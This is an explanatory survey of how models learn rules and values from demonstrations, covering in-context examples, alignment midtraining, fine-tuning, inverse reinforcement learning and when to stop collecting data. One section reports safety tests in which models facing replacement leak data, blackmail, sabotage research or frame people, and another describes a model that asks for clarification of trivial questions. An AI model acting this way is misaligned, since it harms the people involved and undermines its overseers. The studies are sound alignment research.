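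In simulation, on arrangements of objects held back from training, the success rate was 83.6 per cent with one demonstration and 86.2 per cent with sixteen. On a harder set, where several goals were possible in the same scene, the rates were 63.0 and 69.1 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the first demonstration. With a written instruction and no demonstration, the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 trials on two of the easier tasks.

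A robot can succeed while largely ignoring the demonstration if it recognises the task and does what it usually does. To check for this, Liang and colleagues removed the instruction and demonstrated a different goal from the usual one. Their policy pursued the demonstrated goal 75 per cent of the time. A second version, whose compressor learned only from errors in the robot's actions, did so 34 per cent of the time. When two demonstrations differed only in which object the robot put away first, the first policy followed the order shown in 84 per cent of trials and the second in 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Extra demonstrations were of little use to the second policy, which largely ignored them. Across three simulated test sets, its success rate slipped from 67 to 64 per cent when it got eight demonstrations instead of one.

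A real two-armed robot, shown videos of human hands as demonstrations, succeeded in 15 of 25 trials across five unfamiliar tasks with one video and 21 of 25 with eight, though 25 trials are too few to measure the gain precisely. The robot can handle new objects, layouts and goals, but only by combining types of movement it practised in training. Liang and colleagues don't claim that it can learn a new type of movement from its prompt.

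### When more examples stop helping

Most of the gain in accuracy typically comes from the first few examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 42 per cent with one example, 78 with four, 85 with eight, 89.3 with sixteen and 89.6 with thirty-two. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested whether five small models could tell if one sentence follows from another. A few examples representing each possible answer often worked at least as well as a larger set.

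The point at which more examples stop helping depends on the model and the task. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 gained little on algebra problems after about 10 examples and usually got worse beyond 50. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B improved up to 256 examples on a set of science questions, scoring 76 per cent, then fell to 73 per cent with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reported a sharp drop in performance beyond 900 examples. Stronger models seem to make better use of long prompts. GPT-5 kept improving between 64 and 512 examples of altered arithmetic. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra had to work out the layout of a network from a list of moves through it, and exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 32 examples.

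A perfect Bayesian learner with the right prior would never do worse, on average, with more examples, so the declines reflect limits in how the networks use their prompts. One limit is prompt length. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with much longer ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68 to 27 per cent. Using fewer of the long examples, to keep the prompt within its original length, restored accuracy.

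The content of the examples can also lower a model's score. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) studied a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored 58.3 per cent without examples and 55.9 per cent with them. When the researchers left the examples in the prompt but stopped the model from attending to them as it answered, the score rose to 59.3 per cent.

Examples help least when the task is already clear. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave worked solutions to models trained to reason at length, then tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Every model did worse with the solutions than without them, and the drop in performance grew with more solutions. It is clear what a competition problem asks for without an example, so the solutions had little ambiguity to remove.

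The repair firm can decide how many examples to use by holding back some toll calls and adding examples to the prompt until the score on those calls stops rising. If the score levels off too low, the firm can try fine-tuning the model's weights instead. In the test where prompting gained almost nothing between 16 and 32 examples, fine-tuning was still improving at 32.

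## Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations of values

If examples in a prompt don't work well enough, a firm can fine-tune the model on them. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text, with prompts as the situations and good answers as the actions.

Developers use fine-tuning to teach values as well as tasks. A value here is a preference, such as one for affordable things, that determines which action to choose in many kinds of situations. Developers want the model to apply the value even in situations that no demonstration covers.

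### The thousand examples of 2023

The best-known answer to how many examples this takes is 1,000. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on that many carefully chosen prompts and answers. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and at least as good as that of an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use.

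Later work on tasks partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised one model's score on school mathematics to 72 per cent, while unadapted models scored between 3 and 30 per cent. But the examples have to suit the task. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of the task itself worked far better than the LIMA examples on mathematics and multi-step questions.

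All 1,000 training answers in the LIMA study demonstrate a tone and a layout, but only 13 demonstrate how to turn down a harmful request. The model answered safely on 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The study is therefore good evidence about learning a style from 1,000 examples, but weak evidence about learning a value from 13.

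Fine-tuning also does more to a model's values than the hypothesis implies. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models take on the stances expressed in their fine-tuning answers and mostly keep them through later training on preference comparisons. The usual comparison datasets change these stances little because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the two answers differed more in the values they expressed, the comparisons could override what the model had learned in fine-tuning. A developer who collects examples only for their style is therefore also teaching the model whatever values the answers express.

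### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may care about price, favour American things, or just like cream cheese. As with "nearest" and "cheapest", more such choices would not show which explanation is right. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can determine which explanation a model learns by giving it the reason before fine-tuning it on the choices.

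They wrote two specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. The experiment then had three steps:

- Each of two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, trained on a varied set of synthetic documents discussing one of the specifications. Researchers call this midtraining, because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
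- Both copies trained on exactly the same chat transcripts expressing the cheese preferences.
- The researchers asked each copy for preferences on subjects that the transcripts never mentioned, and counted how often its answers matched the value in its documents.

The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Control models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed the values less strongly. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times.

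By the odds calculation for prompts, the cheese transcripts can't change the odds between the two values, affordability and America, but the documents changed the starting odds. The transcripts still help, presumably because they train the model to act on whichever value it now associates with those cheeses.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, re-ran the experiment on six models and asked for stricter evidence. Documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. To isolate the combined effect, they calculated

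T(both) − T(transcripts only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how often the model favours the value. Suppose the rates are 60 per cent with both, 42 with transcripts only, 50 with documents only and 40 with neither. The result is 60 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 8 points, which neither ingredient explains alone.

Across six models and two values, six of Baines and colleagues' twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest America effect, 16 points, but no affordability effect. Mistral-Nemo had the reverse, a 20-point affordability effect and no America effect. The researchers had to rebuild some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model only once per condition, so their numbers are rough. Even so, it looks like the cheese result can happen, but a developer can't count on it with a new model.

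### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning demonstrations were single-turn conversations with no tools and no such temptation. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

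| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The table gives the share of trials with a misaligned action. Training on documents alone did not come close to the result in the bottom row. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that a model normally trains on the documents before any chat training. For this test, the researchers used models that already had chat training, to see whether the method would improve finished products.

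They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every size. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many demonstrations for a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations lacked written reasoning and about 10 times as many when they included it. A factor of 40 means that 2,000 demonstrations with the documents give a similar result to 80,000 without them, although this comparison doesn't count the documents themselves as training data.

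Qwen3-32B caught up when trained on many demonstrations that included written reasoning, and both versions then took almost no misaligned actions. The test can't rank models that score this close to zero, so a harder one might still show a difference. The curve also comes from a single training run at each size.

Li and colleagues also compared a specification of five bare rules with versions that added either the reasons for each rule or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases. Sub-rules cut this to 12 per cent and reasons to 2 per cent. However, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that rules taught with and without reasons held up about equally when later training rewarded breaking them.

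### Demonstrations that include the reasons

Demonstrations can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in test scenarios. Anthropic first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but this had surprisingly little effect.

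They then generated answers to such scenarios with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted, but now usually explained why.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant resists and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
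| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In those conversations the user, not the assistant, is tempted to break a rule, and the assistant only gives advice, so the data look much less like the test. Training on them still matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

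A refusal alone fits many rules, including "refuse whenever a scenario looks like this one". A model that learned that rule would pass the test but misbehave elsewhere. An explanation provides more evidence about the rule, because a narrow rule and a general principle would produce different explanations for the same refusal. Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail during the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on scenarios resembling the test.

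The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers, because Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data using the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's specification for its models). Without that rewriting step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent, nearly as high as with no fine-tuning. Under either explanation, the content of the answers mattered far more than their number.

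### How few contrary examples it takes

Baines and colleagues tested a problem very close to the repair firm's. A model acts as a dispatcher who assigns trading voyages to crews. It can pick the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that never mentions price and gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year. The researchers midtrained some copies of a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 demonstrations in which both rules led to the same crew.

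On new cases where the rules disagreed, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the price-trained copy picked the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 2 per cent of the demonstrations (164) with cases that went against the documents, these rates fell to 13 and 46 per cent respectively.

Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but a perfect Bayesian learner would have switched more completely than either copy did. The 8,028 ambiguous demonstrations have no bearing on the choice between the rules. The other 164 all favored the same rule, and by the earlier odds calculation, six of them would be enough to overturn a starting preference of a million to one. The danger for a developer is that the 164 might be mistakes. The learner has no way to detect this, and the thousands of ambiguous examples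 don't offset them.

The developer might not notice the switch either, because in conversation the charter-trained copy could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The result of the safety test is less fragile. When Baines and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B, making 2 per cent of the demonstrations contrary raised the rate of misaligned actions from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model without the documents. With 20 per cent contrary demonstrations, the rate for the model with the documents returned to its starting level of 67 per cent.

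Documents about a particular rule were also a poor substitute for demonstrations of it. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The large model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time when it had been given documents about them, compared with 19 per cent for a control without those documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent.

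### Why the effect vanished at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behave well, trained another on documents in which such systems behave badly, and gave a third neither set. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

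On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on no documents. On tests of the model acting as an agent, the average scores were indistinguishable. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving systems behaved better, and the researchers could not explain why.

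The set-ups differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement.

| | Documents | Demonstrations of values | Later reinforcement learning | Effect of the documents on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own specification, with reasons | Yes | None | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI | In some versions | On refusing harm | Persisted |
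| OpenAI | Fictional scenarios about AI systems in general | None | On mathematics, code and reasoning | No consistent effect |

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its result agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that documents do little without accompanying demonstrations. The effect of Anthropic's documents persisted through reinforcement learning even in a version without special demonstrations, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's did not reward keeping the values.

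Other experiments suggest that the effect of value documents depends heavily on later training. Baines and colleagues trained a midtrained dispatcher on the same ambiguous cases in two ways. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the dispatcher learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their value documents disappeared after 5,000 unrelated instruction-tuning examples.

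In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried both demonstrations and documents on a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, mostly advice on difficult situations. The tests included a therapy session with a client who keeps escalating a delusion, and a five-turn conversation with a model instructed to provoke lapses. Demonstrations improved behaviour on every test, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most tests, but the team spent many weeks getting them to work without damaging the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably act on them.

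The team also ran into an ordinary identification problem. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, they collected examples of it doing so. Each example was sensible, but the set had no clear requests with direct answers, so it also fitted the rule "always ask". The model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary training conversations helped with gaps of this kind.

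### Predicting what else will change

Training on one value can also change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that making models more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They ask whether a developer could predict such side effects before training.

One study fine-tuned separate copies of four models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value per copy, with about 4,000 or 5,000 examples per value. It then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each copy's support for the other values changed. The task was to predict which pairs of values would gain or lose support together.

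Comparing the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the actual changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual changes. The best methods compared the model's internal activity for answers that support a value with its activity for answers that oppose it, then checked whether two values produced similar differences. These methods reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 for any measure of similarity. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. That could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but the developer would still need to run the tests.

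### Extracting a reward from the demonstrations

Fine-tuning produces a policy but no statement of what the demonstrations had in common. It also maximises likelihood, which can fail when many answers are correct. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses the demonstrations to build a reward function that a person can read.

Their method reduces each answer to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. The researchers train a simple classifier to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's own. The classifier uses the eight numbers, their squares and the products of each pair, so it has only 44 weights besides a constant. Its score becomes the reward, and the researchers train the model to raise that score while repeatedly refitting the classifier to the model's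 latest answers.

The expert demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote separately for adults and for children. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained 3-billion-parameter model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 58% | 79% |
| Learned reward | 65% | 72% |
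| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 66% | 86% |

With 500 demonstrations, the learned reward did modestly better than fine-tuning, though the margins of error overlap. With 4,000, fine-tuning did better, and using both did better still. This is the expected pattern when a reward has far fewer parameters to estimate than a policy.

Much of the gain may come from the choice of features. A version that rewarded the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without learning from demonstrations, also reached 72 per cent. The learned weights made a clear difference only after fine-tuning, when the model reached 86 per cent with them and 74 per cent with the plain average. As with the earlier feature-matching methods, the reward can't represent a value that none of the chosen features measures.

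## Measuring what is still undetermined and deciding when to stop

However the firm trains its software, it has to decide when it has enough demonstrations. Engineers often stop when the policy no longer changes as new demonstrations come in, or when it correctly predicts demonstrations they kept out of training.

Software trained on the dispatcher's log would pass both checks, because the nearest van was also the cheapest on every call in the log. After a few shifts, it settles on sending the nearest van, and it predicts every held-out call correctly. Neither result shows whether it will do what she wants once the bridge toll starts and the nearest van is no longer always the cheapest.

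### Asking how much the policy could lose

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different question: given everything the expert might plausibly want, how much could the learner's policy lose? Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives every reward function a probability instead of picking one:

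P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

Here P(R) is the prior for reward R, and P(D | R) is the probability that a softmax expert with that reward would produce the demonstrations D. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior. After each new demonstration, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Update the posterior and draw a large sample of reward functions from it, using a random search that visits plausible rewards more often.
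2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward. This is the policy the learner would use.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the learner's loss, (best − learner's) / (best − random), where each term is the average total reward of a policy.
4. Sort the losses and take one high enough to be a safe upper bound on the 95th percentile.
5. Stop if that loss is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

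A loss of 0 means the learner does as well as possible under that reward, and a loss of 1 means it does no better than acting at random. Without the division, a threshold would mean little, because the scale of an inferred reward is arbitrary.

Step 4 needs some care, because a sample can underestimate the percentile. Each sampled loss has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so all n of them do with probability 0.95ⁿ. The largest loss is therefore a safe bound with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95 per cent at n = 59. More generally, the j-th smallest of n losses is a safe bound with probability

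Σ C(n, i) × 0.95ⁱ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to j − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With 59 samples, only the largest loss will do. With 100 the second largest is enough, and with 1,000 the 39th largest, so a bigger sample gives a tighter bound.

These are samples of reward functions, so drawing them takes computing time but none of the expert's time. The formula assumes independent draws, but neighbouring draws from a random search tend to resemble each other, so 59 is a minimum.

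### What the procedure makes of a tie

Suppose the learner initially gives "nearest" three times the probability of "cheapest". The log can't change that ratio, so about 250 of 1,000 sampled rewards favour low cost. Trinh and colleagues compute the losses in the environment of the demonstrations. Under the flat rate, sending the nearest van loses nothing under either reward, so the tie does not delay stopping, which is right if the flat rate will last.

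If the engineer instead computes the losses for next year's calls, tolls included, each of the 250 rewards might give a loss of 0.4. The 39th largest loss is then 0.4 whether the log has a thousand calls or a million. The engineer has reason to collect more of the same data while the bound is still falling, and a different kind once it has levelled off above the threshold.

In this example, one toll call could be enough. If 5 per cent of her choices are slips and she sends the nearest van despite the toll, the share of rewards that favour low cost drops from 25 per cent to under 2 per cent, and the bound falls to zero.

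But the learner can also pass the test because of its prior alone. If it starts out thinking "nearest" is 100 times as plausible as low cost, only about ten of the 1,000 rewards favour low cost. The 39th largest loss is then zero, so the procedure stops before the learner has seen any call that could distinguish the two.

### How well it worked

Trinh and colleagues first tried the bound on simulated grids of 25 cells with four features, where each demonstration was one correct move. The bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and it was almost always at least as high as the true loss. The learner required more demonstrations when the researchers deliberately gave it redundant or unclear ones.

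They then compared the procedure with the two usual checks in four simulated tasks. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls both when a learner stops too early and when it doesn't stop even though its policy is already good enough. In the grid and driving tasks, the new procedure scored close to the maximum of 1. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but was much less accurate. The new procedure was about as accurate as checking against held-out demonstrations and needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations. In the two tasks with continuous situations, landing a spacecraft and steering around lava, both usual checks needed far more demonstrations than the new procedure.

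Eleven people also taught the learner in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The table shows the share of situations they had to demonstrate and their average rating (out of 5) of how well the final policy matched what they wanted.

| Stopping rule | Grid: demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the loss (threshold 0.3) | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
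| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With people, the new rule needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than it did in the simulations, perhaps because people pick informative cases, while the simulated ones were random. People made mistakes in 14 per cent of the grid demonstrations and 8 per cent of the driving ones. In a separate simulation, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until about 30 per cent of the demonstrations were bad, but the rate of premature stops passed 5 per cent when about 20 per cent were bad.

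Older guarantees ask for vastly more data. For a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, Trinh and colleagues calculate that the 2004 bound of Abbeel and Ng requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and that of Syed and Schapire 3,654,126. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the counts are 64,963 and 146,166. The first figure is what Abbeel and Ng's formula gives for four features and a discount factor of 0.95:

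(2 × 4)/(0.1 × 0.05)² × ln(2 × 4/0.05) = 320,000 × 5.075 ≈ 1,624,000.

The second figure, from Syed and Schapire's bound, has 18 where the first has 2 × 4 (twice the number of features), so their bound is lower only when there are more than nine features.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older bounds, which hold for any expert, softmax or not, and can be computed before anyone collects data. The newer procedure needs only a handful of demonstrations because it uses the specific demonstrations collected, together with a prior and a model of the expert.

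A firm that already has working software may care more about beating it than about getting close to the best policy. Trinh and colleagues adapt the procedure to bound the percentage improvement over an existing policy, and they report F1 scores of 0.95 or higher. Their formula divides by the old policy's total reward, so it gives the wrong sign when that total is negative, as it is for a dispatcher whose rewards are all costs.

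### Disagreement between models

Drawing samples from a posterior is difficult for a neural network with billions of weights. Engineers usually train an ensemble instead, which is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points, and check where the models disagree. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe the most common measure of disagreement, the variance of the models' predictions about which of two options a person will prefer. If ten models split five to five, the variance is 0.25. If they split nine to one, it is 0.09, and if they all agree, it is zero. Training ten large models takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and Biyik track the uncertainty in a small number of combinations of the weights and can draw as many models as they like from those.

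Models can disagree widely even when they differ only by chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman.

Some of that spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any choice. For this reason, the ensembles in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, include a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. A firm should compare the models on the difference between their scores for two answers, not on their scores for one answer.

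Disagreement between models is also different from indifference between answers. Suppose ten models each give the first of two answers a 50 per cent chance of winning. They all predict that people are evenly split, so one more person's choice would reveal little. If five models give it 95 per cent and five give it 5 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but a person's choice would be strong evidence about which five are wrong. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which is zero bits in the first case and 0.71 bits in the second.

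*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network, and a method that computes a posterior for the last layer only. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and the methods that leave that model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained on human preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

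The starting model can also hide disagreement. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had ten leading reward models score every item in their vocabulary as a one-word answer. The team had earlier asked two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom".

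Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on top of both models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a version built on a third model, Qwen, differed from both.

Ten reward models built on Llama would all start with the same leaning, so their agreement on "Freedom" would be weak evidence about the people who supplied the preferences. An ensemble would need members built on different base models to reveal that shared leaning.

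### Estimates that look more certain than they are

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an engineer can look for the flat directions that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe, in which changing the weights doesn't change the expert's behaviour. The demonstrations add no information in a flat direction, so the posterior there stays as wide as the prior. Comparing the two widths in each direction shows what the demonstrations have not determined.

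This works only if the computed posterior is accurate. Many large-scale methods save computation by treating the weights as independent, which is called the mean-field approximation. In the earlier case, every kilometre costs 50 pence, so we can learn only the combined penalty for an extra kilometre from the log. In the table, the weights on kilometres and pounds each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and the log is long enough to fix the combined penalty to within about 0.1.

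| Standard deviation of the estimate | Weight on kilometres | Weight on pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Exact posterior, 100 times as many calls | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean-field approximation, 100 times as many calls | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The approximation measures how far each weight could change with the other held fixed, so it doesn't account for both changing together. It therefore gives near certainty on a question that can't be answered from the log.

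In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use this approximation to infer the objective a language model has learned. They trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained models' text with the original models' text. The posterior narrowed with each of five rounds of data, which they take as evidence that the ambiguity was falling.

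That evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure adds up the logarithms of the variances, so it can fall a long way while the posterior stays wide in one direction, and the approximation might not show that width. Processing the data in five rounds instead of one made the posterior far narrower, but accuracy on pairs of texts was about the same, at 75 and 76 per cent. If both runs used the same data, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior in each.

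Bou and colleagues also ran a more convincing test of the inferred reward by training models on it. A model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

In another test, they planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. The variance of the inferred reward was higher for a text from a prompt with a keyword than for one from a prompt without 86 to 88 per cent of the time, while the toxicity classifier did little better than chance. But the variance of a weighted sum rises almost automatically as the features become more unusual. It can help detect an unfamiliar keyword, but it would probably miss a shortcut that is present throughout the training data, as the camera viewpoint was for the robots.

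### The worst case over every reward that fits

A posterior gives little weight to an implausible reward, however much damage it would do if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach treats all rewards in the feasible set alike, so a lopsided prior can't hide the tie between "nearest" and "cheapest".

One illustration uses a simulated road on which an imaginary person, Alice, values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner isn't given these values. It has six pieces of feedback from Alice, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, and must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39.

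Among the rewards that fit Alice's feedback, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error as large as 1.64. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback don't even establish which policy she prefers.

However, a single implausible reward can keep the bound high indefinitely. The algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli test also treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so one mistake by Alice could remove her true reward from the set, and the bound would no longer cover it.

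### Tests that separate the surviving rules

The most direct check is to construct a situation in which the rules that still fit the demonstrations lead to different choices. For example, the firm can invent a call that involves a toll and compare the dispatcher's decision, which is evidence of the right rule, with the software's, which is evidence of the rule it learned. The firm needs both decisions, and it can't get them from a random held-out sample of its log, however large, if the log contains no tolls.

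Swapping camera viewpoints exposed the robots' shortcut in this way, and cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted separated the two trading-voyage models. The one-word questions that Christian and colleagues used also distinguish reward models that all rank near the top of a standard benchmark.

The arithmetic behind the 59 sampled rewards also applies to these tests. If the software gets 59 randomly chosen toll calls right in a row, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that it will get at least 95 per cent of such calls right. To be equally confident of 99 per cent, the firm needs to see 299 correct calls in a row. Neither result covers calls with some other complication, such as a closed lane, which the firm would have to think of and test separately.

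### When the right rule is not on the list

The main objection to all these methods is that they search only among the rules the engineer supplied. Suppose the dispatcher avoids sending tired drivers on long trips, but the software has no record of drivers' hours. As the log grows, the posterior for the weights on distance and cost will still narrow, but around the best fit within the reward class, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's estimate does. Eventually almost every sampled reward is the same wrong one, so the computed loss is close to zero and the stopping rule is satisfied. The outputs of an ensemble trained on the same features may agree just as closely. With strict constraints, the feasible set may be empty, which at least exposes the problem.

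A wrong model of the expert also produces false confidence. Suppose the firm assumes that 5 per cent of the dispatcher's choices on toll calls are slips, when the true figure is 30 per cent. If the firm starts at even odds between the rules, a single toll call raises its confidence in one of them to 95 per cent, but the evidence justifies only 70 per cent.

The experiments by Trinh and colleagues don't test the case where the learner is missing a feature. The true rewards in their simulations used the same features as the learner, and the people in their study either received a reward built from those features or designed one themselves. Trinh and colleagues state that their method assumes the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

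Held-out demonstrations are good for detecting a poor fit, though they can't detect a tie. The firm can train a flexible policy class to imitate the dispatcher, using every column of data the firm has, and compare this clone's log loss on held-out calls with that of the best reward in the reward class. If the clone predicts her choices clearly better, the reward class or the model of her errors is missing something. The calls on which the two predictions differ most may show what is missing. This comparison would pick up the tired drivers only if the data include their hours or something that tracks them, such as the time of day.

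The firm can find out how often she slips by watching her on practice calls that have a stated aim. Trinh and colleagues suggest doing this kind of calibration before the demonstrations begin. The firm can also watch for new data that widen the posterior instead of narrowing it, which Bou and colleagues treat as a warning that the data conflict or the reward class is wrong.

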